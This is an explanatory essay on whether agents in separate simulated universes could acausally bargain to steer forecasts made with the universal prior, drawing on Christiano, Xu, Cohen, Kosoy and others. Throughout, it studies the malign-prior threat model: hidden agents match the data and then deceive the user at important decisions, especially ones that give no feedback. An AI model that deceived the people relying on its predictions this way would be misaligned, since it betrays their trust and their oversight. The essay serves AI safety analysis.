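# Acausal compromise: could agents in separate universes share influence over a common predictor?

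## The proposal and the predictor it concerns

Acausal compromise is the idea, from decision theory, that agents who cannot communicate or otherwise affect one another might still settle on common goals and act on them, because each can work out how the others are likely to reason.

An unusual setting for the idea comes from a 2016 blog post by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment. *What does the universal prior actually look like?* discusses an idealised method of prediction that treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the data. Some of those programs simulate whole universes, some of which contain intelligent life. Christiano argued that the inhabitants could work out that somebody might be using their universe as a hypothesis, and could then steer the forecasts to suit themselves. He calls them "consequentialists", meaning only that they have preferences;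 "manipulators" is a plainer name for their role. Many manipulators with opposed goals might try to steer the same forecast. In 2018 Christiano wrote that he would expect them to bargain and pursue compromise values, a single set of goals that they all promote in place of their own.

### The universal prior

A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner starts from before looking at any data. The universal prior, which also goes by the name Solomonoff prior after its inventor Ray Solomonoff, covers every string of data that a computer can print. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives the recipe in roughly this form. Fix a programming language. Take all the programs in it, and give a program that is L bits long the weight 2^−L, which is also the chance of hitting on that program by tossing a fair coin L times. The probability of a string x is then the total weight of the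 programs that produce it:

M(x) = the sum of 2^−length(p) over every program p whose output begins with x

After seeing a string x, a predictor compares the two possible continuations, x0 and x1, and assigns probability M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)) to the next bit being 1. New data eliminate the programs that predicted any bit incorrectly, and the remaining programs keep their weights relative to one another.

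Suppose that only two programs reproduce the data so far. Program A is 100 bits long and program B is 110. Their weights are 2^−100 and 2^−110, so B's ten extra bits reduce its weight by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. If A prints a 0 next and B prints a 1, the predictor gives the 1 a probability of 1/1,025, just under 0.1%. If the next bit is a 1, A is eliminated and B holds all the weight.

Suppose instead that A and B agree for the next million bits. The ratio between their weights stays at 1,024 to 1 throughout, so their correct predictions give the predictor no new reason to favor either program on the bit after that. A malign program can therefore keep its full weight for as long as it matches the data.

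The weights do not depend on how long a program runs. Xu asks which program would best predict what a particular person types next. One candidate simulates the person and the room, another simulates the Earth, and a third simulates the whole universe from its beginning and then picks out the typing. The third does vastly more computation, but it may well be the shortest, because the starting conditions of a universe can be simpler than those of a planet. Most of its length would be instructions for finding the typing. Xu then adds a fourth candidate, which simulates a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating our universe, and prints what they report.

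An indirect program can be shorter than a direct one. Xu invents a version of Python in which the programmer has to type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. For nearly any task, the shortest program in this language puts ordinary Python inside quotation marks and calls a built-in command to run it. If another universe has simpler laws than ours, going through it could shorten a program in much the same way.

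The length of a program also depends on the language, so each language has its own universal prior. A translator between two languages has a fixed length, which limits how far their priors can disagree about any program, but Xu notes that the limit can be large. A universe that takes a few dozen bits to describe in one language may take thousands in another.

No algorithm can compute the universal prior exactly. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?*, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that this limit also applies to the manipulators. Beings inside a program cannot run the prior or simulate anyone else running it, so it is unclear what it would mean for them to search for universes where somebody uses it. A looser reading avoids the worst of this problem. In a 2021 comment on a critical post, *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano retold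 his argument as a story in which the targets were people who "reason about this kind of universal prior". On that reading, a predictor is any reasoner who forecasts by using the universal prior or by thinking about it, and the user is whoever bases decisions on the forecasts.

### From a short program to a corrupted forecast

Christiano's argument starts with a short program that runs a universe. The usual example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Xu estimates that the rule takes about 4 bytes in a favourable language, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life takes 8 bytes (an 8-by-8 block of cells), and the instructions for reading out data take at most 2. He rounds the total to 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable. The estimate for the starting pattern is the weakest of the three, because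 the known results Xu relies on are far simpler than a civilisation: a 10-cell pattern that grows forever and, in a variant of the game, a 12-cell pattern that copies itself.

If we accept that such a short program exists, running it produces agents somewhere in the grid. Those that seek influence spread, and eventually some of them understand their own physics completely and notice that it has a short description. A universe with a short description has a large weight in the universal prior. The agents conclude that their actions slightly affect the forecasts of anyone who uses the prior, and that they can therefore influence universes they could never visit.

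Next, the manipulators simulate many other civilisations, look for cases where someone is about to base an important decision on the universal prior, and reproduce the data that person has been collecting. As long as their output matches the data, their program keeps its weight, while programs that fail to match drop out. When the decision comes, they change the output. In Xu's example, the decision is which program to write and run next, and the manipulators could answer with a program that creates them in the user's world.

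A program that copies the data for a million bits and then cheats need not be longer than one that keeps copying, because the cheating doesn't have to be written into the program. As Xu explains, the program contains only the laws of a universe, a starting pattern and a place to read the output. The universe's inhabitants come up with the plan to be accurate first and dishonest later, so the plan adds nothing to the program's length.

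Uncertainty about whether the inhabitants would make the attempt weakens the argument only slightly. If a civilisation makes the attempt with a probability of only 1%, the weight behind the attempt falls by a factor of 100, which Christiano counts as a loss of about 7 bits (log2 of 100 is 6.6). So the argument only needs civilisations to have a passing interest in other people's predictors.

### Output channels

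To produce a string of bits, a program that simulates a universe also needs an output channel, which is a rule for reading data off some part of that universe. In the Game of Life, the rule might be to report the state of one cell every so many steps. Xu also suggests reporting whether the total number of live cells is odd or even. A rule for our universe might print a 1 for every hour, from 2100 on, in which there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon. Anyone able to move iron to the Moon would control that program's output. But this rule is long, so it carries very little weight. Manipulators would look for the shortest rules whose output they can control, and they could send their message through many channels at once.

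Agents may be unable to exploit the very shortest rules. A program that reads a cell from the first moment of the universe prints an enormous number of bits before anyone is alive to influence them. Xu reports Christiano's reply that the intended model, the program that predicts the data by describing the real process behind it, faces the same difficulty, because it also has to start reading at some late time and particular place. A starting time can also be enormous and still take few bits to write down.

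When the data come from a camera, the intended model must simulate our physics, find the camera, and turn the state of its sensor into bits. The people who built the camera gave no thought to how easily a program could find it, but this is the manipulators' main concern. In Christiano's 2021 story, they run high-energy experiments of a kind that never occurs in nature, arrange matter into clumps the size of stars, and build vast numbers of cameras, hoping that some short rule singles out their activity. He believes that they would control far more of the possible rules than happen to read any one camera on Earth. He grants that they are at a disadvantage because they come later in history than the camera, when more is going on in the world, so a rule has more to search through before it reaches them.

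The manipulators in Christiano's scenario never learn whether their attempt worked. His critics doubt that agents in that position could influence the predictor, and Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, gives the argument some credence but still has many reservations.

### The anthropic update

The manipulators now have a universe with a short description and a tolerable channel, but they still have to produce the right data, and there are more possible strings of data than anyone could imitate. They can ignore nearly all of them, including strings from universes without life and strings where nothing depends on the forecast. They can also ignore predictors whose language makes the manipulators' universe long to describe, since they would have hardly any weight there. So they concentrate on important decisions that rely on predictors whose languages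 favour universes like theirs. The literature calls this the anthropic update, because the manipulators start from the fact that their own universe is simple in a particular language and infer which predictors they could influence.

Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable version of the prior, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important, so between one case in a billion and one in a trillion meets both conditions. A civilisation that concentrates on those cases can give each of them a billion to a trillion times more attention than if it tried to cover every case, an advantage of 30 to 40 bits.

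Whether that is enough depends on how much of the prior's weight the manipulators control before any data arrive. Call that share c, and let d be the share of the honest programs' weight that falls on the cases worth influencing. Within those cases, the manipulators can imitate the honest programs and scale the weights up by 1/d. This gives them c/d times the honest programs' weight there, so they have more influence if c is larger than d. Christiano thinks c is probably much larger.

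Whether the manipulators beat the honest programs depends on estimates that are all guesses. If the manipulators hold one part in 2^30 at the start and the update gives them 40 bits, they win by a factor of 1,024. If they have only a single universe, which takes 128 bits to specify by Xu's other estimate, they lose by a factor of 2^88 with the same update. Xu also estimates that it takes at least a million bytes to specify that somebody is making an important decision with one particular version of the prior. That would make d so small that neither 30 bits nor 128 would matter, though he admits this figure is somewhat circular.

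The update leads every civilisation to focus on the predictors that favour it, and a predictor that favours one simple universe is likely to favour others too. A user who attracts one manipulator should therefore expect several.

### The exchange of 2018

In *Weak arguments against the universal prior being malign* (14 June 2018), X4vier, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, drew a sceptical conclusion from the crowding. X4vier argued that manipulators could seldom reach a simple output channel or discover what their universe had received as input, and that the necessary computation would take resources they would rather use for other things.

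In the comments, X4vier expanded on the objection about how much computing power manipulation would take. Manipulators would have to simulate all sorts of universes to find the ones they cared about, and then perhaps simulate their own to find a channel. They would get only "a pretty measly influence over our beliefs", because they would be competing with many other manipulators, from universes about as simple as theirs, who wanted opposing things. X4vier thought they might prefer to use the computing power in their own universe, for instance to simulate happy copies of themselves.

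Christiano was the person who answered. He defends the original post as his own throughout the discussion, which opens with a point about output channels that Xu credits to him by name.

Christiano's main answer was that crowding cannot protect the predictor from manipulation. If few civilisations try to manipulate the prior, each has a great deal of influence, which gives others a reason to join in. If so many try that the influence is hardly worth having, the prior is already full of manipulators, and X4vier has conceded the point. Christiano accepted that falling returns would limit the number who try, but argued that civilisations would stop joining only when manipulators already held a large majority of the probability.

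That answer addresses the user's position. The manipulators are still in the poor position X4vier described, spending resources on a contest in which their efforts largely frustrate each other. Christiano responded to this in one further sentence, writing that he had a different view of how well acausal coordination works and would expect an agreement to use the influence "in service of compromise values", though he understood this to be "a minority view". X4vier replied, "Okay, I agree."

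He gave no argument for the compromise there, and neither did anyone else in the thread. Another participant asked whether anyone had described even a toy collection of worlds in which attempting acausal trade would be rational. Someone mentioned a theorem about programs that can prove things about each other's source code, but no one described such a collection.

Christiano returned to the subject in the 2021 story and gave manipulators a motive to compromise. If they conclude that their advantage over honest programs is large, he wrote, they will find that they are mostly competing with each other. He thought it "reasonably likely" that they would make bargains early in their history to avoid wasting resources. They would then use only the resources that manipulators as a group need to dominate the forecasts. Such a compromise would save resources for everyone in it and make manipulation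 more attractive than X4vier supposed, since the parties would no longer be working to undo each other's efforts.

### Cooperating without contact

It is unclear whether the manipulators would honour such a bargain, because they live in separate universes and their actions combine only in the sum that a predictor takes over programs. The standard model for this kind of problem is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself.

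Two exact copies of one person sit in separate rooms. Each chooses to cooperate or defect, and neither can signal to the other. If both cooperate they get 3 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

Causal decision theory tells an agent to choose the act with the best effects. Nothing done in one room affects the other, so the agent treats the copy's choice as settled. Defecting yields 5 rather than 3 if the copy cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the copy defects. The agent therefore defects, the copy does the same, and each gets 1.

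Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news. My copy and I reason alike, so my cooperating is strong evidence that my copy cooperates too. If our choices match 99% of the time, the expected payoff is 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 for cooperating and 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04 for defecting. An evidential decision theorist therefore cooperates, and with these payoffs would do so whenever the chance of a match is above 5/7, or about 71%.

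Functional decision theory also recommends cooperation, but for a different reason. It treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure, and selects the output that would have the best results if every instance of the procedure produced it. Exact copies run the same procedure, so both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. The two theories differ when choices are correlated for some other reason. An evidential decision theorist counts any correlation that remains after accounting for everything known, while a functional decision theorist counts it only if the other party's behaviour depends on the same procedure or on a prediction of it.

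Manipulators evolved under different physics and want different things, so they are not copies of each other. Much of the dispute is about how much of this reasoning applies to them. Xu is optimistic and writes that manipulators sharing influence over a decision would not defect against each other, for the reasons that motivate functional decision theory.

Even on that view, a good deal has to go right before there is a compromise to honour:

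1. The manipulators need enough influence over some predictor, after paying for it, that a share is worth having.
2. Each of them has to identify the others and learn roughly what they want, without being able to observe any of them.
3. They have to arrive separately at the same way of dividing the value, with no chance to haggle over it.
4. Each needs a reason to keep its side of the bargain when nobody can check whether it does or punish it if it doesn't.
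5. They have to avoid the kind of conflict that starts when one party commits itself to a demand before considering what the others will demand, and the others have done the same.

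## What the manipulators would have to share, and what fighting over it costs

If manipulators had no real influence over any predictor, they would have nothing to divide, and it wouldn't matter whether they could find each other or keep a bargain. Whether they have influence depends on how long their programs are compared with the honest ones. People who have tried to estimate this have reached opposite conclusions.

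### Is there any influence to share?

The most detailed estimate came from a 2021 exchange between Christiano and Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher. Cohen's objection, in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, began with the output channel. A program writes its output where nothing inside the simulated universe can read it, so the inhabitants never learn what they have printed. For every program that prints a 1 on some event, an equally likely program prints a 0 on the same event. Cohen concluded that the inhabitants could not aim for any particular output.

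Christiano replied that a wrong guess wastes a channel but does no other harm. A manipulator who wants the next bit to be a 1 encodes the data so far followed by a 1. If the channel flips every bit, its output doesn't match the data and the program is ruled out. The ambiguity halves the weight of both the manipulators and the intended model. Cohen came to accept that the inhabitants have some control, since writing a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere in their world makes that string more likely to appear in the output, but he still thought the control was very slight.

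The two then argued about what the manipulators are competing against. Cohen proposed a program that searches possible universes for data streams behind important decisions and prints those streams in proportion to their weight in the prior. It would make the anthropic update directly, without a civilisation that could cheat at the end. He compared its estimated length with that of the manipulators' route, and gave ranges for where his estimates might end up after another hour's thought.

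| Component | Cohen's estimate in bits | His range |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulators emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not yet begun when they do | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly at a channel they can control | 40, later 25 | 18–150, later 15–60 |
| They decide to imitate the data behind important decisions | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to cheat | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the manipulators | 96, later 81 | |
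| Direct program | 30 | 18–100 |

On the first set of figures, the manipulators are 66 bits behind, a factor of about 7 × 10^19. Cohen cut the 40-bit figure to 25 after Christiano asked whether he meant the simplest channel an advanced civilisation could control, which reduces the gap to 51 bits, a factor of about 2 × 10^15. The ranges are wide enough that the manipulators could instead be ahead.

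Christiano objected to adding up the first three items. He argued that if Cohen's program can scan universes for important decisions, another program can scan them for a conspicuous pattern that a civilisation built to be read. He thought the second scan was extremely likely to be easier to specify. Cohen agreed that scanning would save many bits, but his very preliminary view was that the two programs were within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

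The last two items, which concern motivation, total 20 bits, meaning that only one civilisation in a million makes the attempt. Christiano called this "surprisingly low but not totally indefensible". Part of Cohen's reasoning was that most civilisations trying to control their output would be trying to survive, and would never cheat for fear that their simulation would end at the first wrong bit. If the two scans are about equally long, these 20 bits decide the matter, although Christiano thought a scan for deliberately built patterns would avoid much of the penalty. He named motivation as his main uncertainty.

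John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, raised a more general doubt in a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Given enough data, the universal prior predicts as well as the best program in any world that a computer could generate. Manipulators who want to keep their weight must predict equally well, so they have no room to mislead. Wentworth noted that this guarantee covers only computable worlds, which excludes a world whose events depend on an uncomputable predictor. A commenter added a more damaging exception. Some important decisions never produce feedback, and manipulators who can recognise those decisions can cheat only on them. Wentworth thought this was closer to the core problem than his own explanation.

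Even where the guarantee holds, it limits the predictor's total error but not when the errors occur. If the intended model is 1,000 bits long, the predictor can lose at most 1,000 bits of accuracy relative to it over the whole future. A wrong forecast made with 99.9% confidence loses about 10 bits, so the guarantee allows about 100 of them. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, one participant relied on such a bound for a time-limited version of the prior. Another replied that a program with goals could wait as long as it liked before making the false prediction it cared about.

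In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist doubts that manipulators could plan well enough to use their influence. They can't run the universal prior, so they have to study people who use some computable substitute. A substitute chosen for practical work will favour programs that finish quickly, and a program that runs an entire universe is extremely slow. Also, if the user's predictor runs the manipulators' universe, then the manipulators' simulation of the user contains a slower copy of themselves, so it shows the user reading their output only long after they produced it. Commenters replied that planning doesn't require a full simulation, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess what will impress it without building a copy of it. nostalgebraist grants that shortcuts may exist, but thinks working out which forecast to want would be much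 harder than working out which channel to use.

Cole Wyeth moved in the other direction. He used to think it was reasonable for a predictor to suspect it is in a simulation, so the manipulators' influence didn't count as an attack. Conversations at a 2025 conference persuaded him that the universal prior makes a mistake people don't make, because it doesn't build in the assumption that it is running on a computer. Under the prior, its data might come from inside a star, and specifying that they come from a machine someone uses to make decisions takes extra bits. The manipulators' hypothesis doesn't need most of those extra bits, since manipulators only target decision-makers. Wyeth still guesses that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice". One obstacle he lists is that rival manipulators may have to coordinate, which could be hard because beings in computable universes may struggle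 to reason about one another.

I find it hard to see how anyone could settle this with estimates as loose as Cohen's and Christiano's.

Christiano concludes from the comparison that the outcome is close to all or nothing. The manipulators control every important prediction if their route is the shorter one, and might capture a tiny fraction if it is longer. So if there is any influence to share, there is probably a great deal.

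### Manipulators who pull in opposite directions

Xu considers an objection he calls "canceling influence". Many civilisations try to steer the same forecast, and they are unlikely to share preferences, so on average as many push a decision one way as the other. Each can predict that its expected influence is tiny and decide not to try. If some try anyway, their efforts cancel out.

A small invented example shows a difficulty with this. The intended model gives the next bit a 90% chance of being a 1. One manipulator, with 100 times the intended model's weight, wants the user to expect a 1, and another with the same weight wants the user to expect a 0. The forecast for a 1 is then

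(0.9 + 100) / (1 + 100 + 100) = 50.2%

The two manipulators have cancelled each other out, but they have also outweighed the honest forecast of 90%. Neither has a reason to stop alone. If the one pushing for a 1 gives up while the other continues, the forecast drops by 49 percentage points, to 0.9/101, or 0.9%.

*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* quotes a related reply from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory. Dai says a user who expects interference from many simulators would have strong reasons to work out how their interventions are distributed, instead of assuming that they cancel out.

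Xu answers the objection differently. Weight falls exponentially with length, so a single simple universe may hold most of the influence over any given version of the prior. Civilisations with different values also care about different decisions. For a particular decision, very few civilisations may be both simple enough to matter and interested in the result.

This answer keeps manipulation possible but removes the need for a compromise. If one universe is 20 bits simpler than its nearest rival, it has about a million times the rival's weight. A manipulator in that universe can take what it wants without bargaining, because a rival's consent would gain it almost nothing.

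How likely such a gap is depends on how quickly universes with manipulators become more common as programs get longer. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, but it also allows up to twice as many programs. Some simple cases, again invented, show the range:

- With one such universe at every length, the simplest holds half the manipulators' weight, the next a quarter, and so on.
- If the number grows by half with every extra bit, the simplest holds a quarter.
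- If the number doubles with every bit for ten lengths in a row, the simplest holds only a tenth.

One manipulator can dominate almost totally only if its program is several bits shorter than any other manipulator's. Nobody knows whether the shortest programs that produce intelligent life are spaced like that, and the answer would depend on the programming language.

Domination might also grow over time. Xu suggests that manipulators who take over a user's universe could use it to influence the prior again and take over more universes. But universes captured this way take more bits to describe, so each adds little to the manipulators' weight. Xu thinks the effect might be quite strong or nonexistent.

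A dominant universe may contain rival parties. A commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argued that people mostly want to defeat their neighbours, so any civilisation able to control its output would be more likely to have "an intergalactic war over what string to output". Xu answered that the exponential weights and acausal trade made such a war unlikely. Neighbours in one universe also have an easier way to avoid war, because they could negotiate, sign treaties and inspect one another's equipment. Compromise is harder when several universes have comparable weight.

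### Why matching each other's effort is wasteful

The case for a bargain between such universes starts from Christiano's suggestion, made about something else, that a civilisation could use fewer resources on average by trying to influence the predictor with only a small probability. Cohen replied that this reduces the expected benefit by the same proportion. Buying a $100 pair of shoes with a probability of 1% costs $1 on average, but you only get the shoes one time in a hundred.

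Christiano answered that the shoe analogy fails because influence is not proportional to weight. If manipulators have r times the intended model's weight, and no other models matter, their share of the forecast is r/(r + 1). At 1,000 times the intended model's weight, they hold 99.9%. If they halve their probability of acting, they have 500 times its weight and hold 99.8%. This halves the resources they expect to use and reduces their share by a tenth of a percentage point. By the same formula, cutting the probability to a hundredth of its original value would still leave them with 10/11, or 91%.

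He added that this could fail if other manipulators were trying to control the same sequence. A civilisation that reduced its effort would then lose influence to these rivals as well as to the intended model, and it could lose far more to the rivals.

Neither Christiano nor Xu works through a contest of this kind, so the one below is made up. Ten manipulators with opposed goals compete for one predictor. At full effort, each has 100 times the intended model's weight, and halving its effort halves its weight. When all ten make a full effort, each holds

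100 / (1,000 + 1) = 9.99%

If one of the ten halves its effort and the others don't, it loses nearly half its influence and holds 50/951, or 5.26%. But if all ten halve their effort, each holds 50/501, or 9.98%, which is only a hundredth of a percentage point less than before.

This example assumes that making a full effort is as bad for a manipulator as losing 4 percentage points of influence, and making half an effort is as bad as losing 2. The table shows one manipulator's influence minus this loss, in percentage points.

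| | The other nine make a full effort | The other nine halve their effort |
|---|---|---|
| It makes a full effort | 9.99 − 4 = 5.99 | 18.15 − 4 = 14.15 |
| It halves its effort | 5.26 − 2 = 3.26 | 9.98 − 2 = 7.98 |

Whatever the others do, a manipulator that treats their choices as settled does better with a full effort. All ten reason the same way and end up with 5.99 each, when they could have had 7.98 each by all halving their efforts. This is the prisoner's dilemma from the two separate rooms, with ten players. It arises whenever a full effort uses up between about 0.02 and 9.5 points. Below that range, the points saved by all halving their efforts don't make up for the small amount of influence that goes to the intended model. Above it, a manipulator facing nine rivals at full effort does better by halving its own.

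The ten manipulators would each gain more by cutting their effort much further than half. If effort uses up points at the same rate, the best common level is about 5% of a full effort, which gives each manipulator 4.9 times the intended model's weight. Each then holds 9.8% of the forecast, or a net 9.6 points after subtracting the 0.2 that the effort uses up. The intended model has the remaining 2%.

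Competition can also leave the manipulators much worse off than the table shows. If they can go beyond what counts here as full effort, each has a reason to keep increasing its effort until all of them have about 225 times the intended model's weight. Each still holds roughly 10% of the forecast, but now uses up 9 points, about nine-tenths of that share's value, competing for it.

### The early bargain

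The manipulators in Christiano's 2021 story anticipate this, since they choose their targets partly by considering what other civilisations will try to influence. In the invented contest, the early bargain he describes would mean going from full effort to 5% of it.

A civilisation that has already built its star-sized beacons can't get the materials back, so an agreement to build fewer of them is most useful before construction starts. It may also be easier to reach before anyone has committed much to a particular plan. Christiano doesn't explain how the civilisations find each other or settle on terms.

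The parties would also have to choose a level of effort without knowing the intended model's weight. Cohen's ranges suggest that their estimate could be off by dozens of bits. If the model had 100 times the weight the ten parties assumed, their low-effort bargain would give each of them 3.3% of the forecast instead of 9.8%, while full effort would have given each of them 9.1%.

Yet this much uncertainty favours reducing effort. Cutting effort to 5% of its full level loses the manipulators between 4 and 5 bits of weight. If they are equally likely to be anywhere from 50 bits behind the intended model to 50 bits ahead, that loss will seldom change the result, because they will usually be too far ahead for the cut to matter or too far behind for full effort to help. On average, the group loses about 4% of the predictor, or 0.4 points per member, while each member saves 3.8 points. Only a group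 that expected to be nearly level with the intended model would have reason to put in a lot of effort.

A more serious doubt is whether effort uses enough resources to be worth bargaining over. Xu points out that because weight falls so quickly with complexity, manipulators may need to control only very small regions of space to get most of the influence available to them. Christiano's story describes many of the methods as requiring extremely few resources. If both are right, the easy channels supply most of the weight and further effort adds little. The ten manipulators might then lose less than 0.02 points each by fighting at full strength, so a bargain to reduce effort would save them almost nothing.

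Research into which predictors to target may take the most resources. In Christiano's story, a civilisation spends a billion billion years of work on it, though this is a tiny fraction of its energies. Xu describes the amount of computation as relatively fixed, so a manipulator needs about as much whether it plans to push hard or gently. Universes without contact can't share their results, so ten civilisations that agree to push gently will still each do the same research. To reduce this duplication, some of them would have to stay out altogether, as most do in a lottery that Xu proposes.

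So a compromise that only limits effort might save a lot or very little. A compromise could also make better use of the influence, since a forecast that ten parties push in different directions may produce decisions that none of them likes. That gain doesn't depend on how many resources the effort uses, but the parties can only get it if they know something about what the others want.

### How many would join

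Christiano's 2018 claim, that manipulators stop joining only once they hold most of the probability, is easy to check in a simplified contest where each manipulator has a fixed weight, w times that of the intended model, and pays a fixed cost to take part. Measure the cost, F, as a fraction of what control of the whole predictor would be worth. With n manipulators taking part, each holds w/(nw + 1). Others keep joining as long as this is more than F, so they stop at roughly the point where

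w / (nw + 1) = F

With n manipulators, each having w times the intended model's weight, the intended model's share is 1/(nw + 1). Manipulators stop joining when this share falls to F/w, where F is the fraction of the prize that each must use to take part. If each manipulator has the same weight as the intended model and taking part requires resources worth 1% of the prize, they keep joining until there are 99 of them and the intended model has 1%. If each has only a tenth of the intended model's weight, they stop at 90 and it keeps 10%. Crowding discourages the next civilisation from joining, as X4vier expected, but by then manipulators already have most of the influence over the user's forecast.

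By the same formula, if each manipulator has only a thousandth of the intended model's weight, the first to join would spend resources worth 1% of the prize to gain a 0.1% share. Nobody would start, and the predictor would stay honest. The entry argument therefore can't show on its own that manipulators have influence. It works only if a typical manipulator's weight is large compared with the resources it spends, which Cohen disputes, and if there are enough potential manipulators to fill the places.

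A successful compromise would attract more manipulators. In the earlier contest, with no limit on effort, ten competing manipulators were each left with about 1 point after subtracting the effort they spent. If the research needed to join also uses up 1 point, the tenth only breaks even and an eleventh stays out. If the ten instead agree to hold back, each keeps 9.6 points, which gives other civilisations a strong reason to join. If every newcomer receives an equal share, civilisations will keep joining until there are nearly 100, each using 1 point's worth of research to gain about 1 point of influence. The resources saved on fighting are then spent on the research needed to join.

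The worst case is that every participant gets an equal share. Later participants would tend to come from more complicated universes, and a civilisation with a thousandth of the others' weight could hardly insist on a tenth of the gains. There may also be far fewer than 100 simple universes that contain manipulators. But the early bargain in Christiano's story saves resources only if the parties can limit who gets a share, and none of them can observe who else is taking part.

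## Finding out who the other manipulators are and what they want

A civilisation that wants to share influence over a predictor can't observe the parties it would share with. It has to work out whether they exist, how much weight their universes have in the user's version of the universal prior, what they want, and whether they think about coordination at all. If it gets this wrong, it may waste influence on a concession to a rival that doesn't exist, or concede to one that benefits but gives nothing back because it never thinks about coordination.

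Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, describes a simple bargain of this kind in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. One agent likes apples but lives in a universe better suited to bananas, and another likes bananas but lives where apples grow well. If each cares about fruit in both universes, both gain when each grows what the other likes. Kosoy says the important questions are how such agents know about each other and what weight they give each other's universes.

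Manipulators can estimate weights more easily than fruit growers can. Once a manipulator knows which programming language the user's prior relies on, it can write a universe as a program in that language and estimate the universe's weight from the program's length. Finding out what lives in that universe takes much more work.

### Running the other universes

The direct method is to write short programs, run them, and watch what evolves. If a universe's laws involve no chance, its program fixes everything that happens there, so a long enough run shows the actual rival rather than something like it.

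The number of programs makes this difficult. In Xu's estimate for the Game of Life, the starting pattern takes 64 bits, which allows 2^64 patterns (about 18 billion billion) under that one rule. Each program also has to run until life appears, develops a civilisation and settles on its goals.

X4vier thought this sort of demand on resources would put manipulators off. Xu replies in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that they can spread it over many universes. Suppose a survey of other universes uses resources worth 1,000 times as much as influence over one predictor. The survey would not be worthwhile for a single target, but with 10,000 targets it uses only a tenth as much per target as influence over that target is worth.

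This reply works better for studying rivals than for studying users. A manipulator has to reproduce a user's data exactly, and Xu concedes that more computation is needed if how people use the prior depends on precise details of their history. To bargain with a rival, the manipulator only needs to know the rival's goals and how it reasons. A catalogue of universes and their inhabitants' goals also stays the same whichever predictor the manipulator considers. Only the weights change with the programming language, and recalculating them takes little computation.

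Users could try to hide the language. Xu suggests letting precise historical data determine which version of the prior they use, so that manipulators would have to simulate that history to learn which universes that version favours. A manipulator that couldn't run the simulation would know neither its own influence nor its rivals'. Xu points out that the defence fails if some civilisations can simulate precise histories with little compute, or if the manipulators can coordinate acausally.

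### Rivals with as much computing power

Simulating a rival in full generally takes at least as much computation as the rival performs. Xu notes that simpler universes might be relatively easy to predict from ones with a lot of computing power. But two equally powerful civilisations can't fully simulate each other. If each devotes all its computing power to the task, the first one's simulation has to contain the second one's simulation of the first, which contains another simulation of the second, and so on, so neither finishes.

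Kosoy argues more generally in Filan's interview that agents predicting each other can't all satisfy realizability, the condition that the true state of the world is among the hypotheses a predictor can consider. Predictors are reliable when this condition holds, but assuming that it holds for every agent creates a kind of paradox. nostalgebraist's objection, that a manipulator simulating its user would have to simulate a slower copy of itself, has a similar structure.

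A civilisation might get around part of the problem by stopping its simulation of a rival before the rival builds computers able to simulate anyone, since the rival's history contains no simulations until then. Any civilisation with enough memory can simulate the history up to that point. A slow computer would take longer, but that hardly matters between universes that share no clock. If the rival has settled on its goals by then, the civilisation can learn what they are, but not whether the rival will eventually decide to compromise, because that decision may depend on what the rival concludes about the civilisation simulating it.

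Some critics think this difficulty makes a compromise impossible. The writer Scott Alexander imagined civilisations in closed universes simulating each other until they adopted common values. Heinen (2022), in *Universes Out of Sync*, replies that acausal trade is impossible whether the simulations are perfect or imperfect. There is good reason to rule out perfect simulations between equals, since each would have to contain the other's simulation of it, and so on without end. The case against imperfect simulations is weaker, because a party that knows only roughly what its rivals want may still gain from a bargain.

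### Estimating the population instead

In a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy proposed getting such rough knowledge from a field she calls metacosmology. It would study which universes with simple laws produce intelligent life and what kinds of minds and civilisations arise in them. Any one of these universes is too complex to predict in much detail, but she expects some statistics of the whole population could be estimated.

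She presents the idea in an allegory in which wizards summon a being of godlike intelligence to save their world. The being wonders why it finds itself in such a special position, and uses metacosmology to conclude that many simple universes contain civilisations inclined to simulate exactly this scene. It also estimates what those civilisations want. The being is the target of manipulation, but a manipulator could use the same theory to study its competitors.

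Gathering statistics could take much less computation than a full search. Suppose that one Game of Life pattern in a billion leads to a civilisation. A manipulator that ran 10 trillion random patterns would find about 10,000 civilisations, enough to estimate the share that hold any particular set of values to within about one percentage point. It would have run fewer than a millionth of the possible patterns.

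A random sample would probably miss an exceptionally simple universe, which might have more weight than all the others together. But such a universe would have a very short program, and there are only about 2 billion programs of up to 30 bits. A civilisation that could run 10 trillion programs could check every one of these and sample the longer ones.

Kosoy's review contains no estimates of this kind, and she left the formal analysis for later. A commenter found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any metacosmological argument, partly because they were unsure whether metacosmology was the right thing to think about. Kosoy thought this doubt came only from not knowing metacosmology. She asked the commenter to imagine that it explained the precise values of some physical constants when no other theory could. Such an explanation would be persuasive, but her example assumes that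 the theory succeeds. Nobody has yet shown that simple universes produce civilisations with predictable goals.

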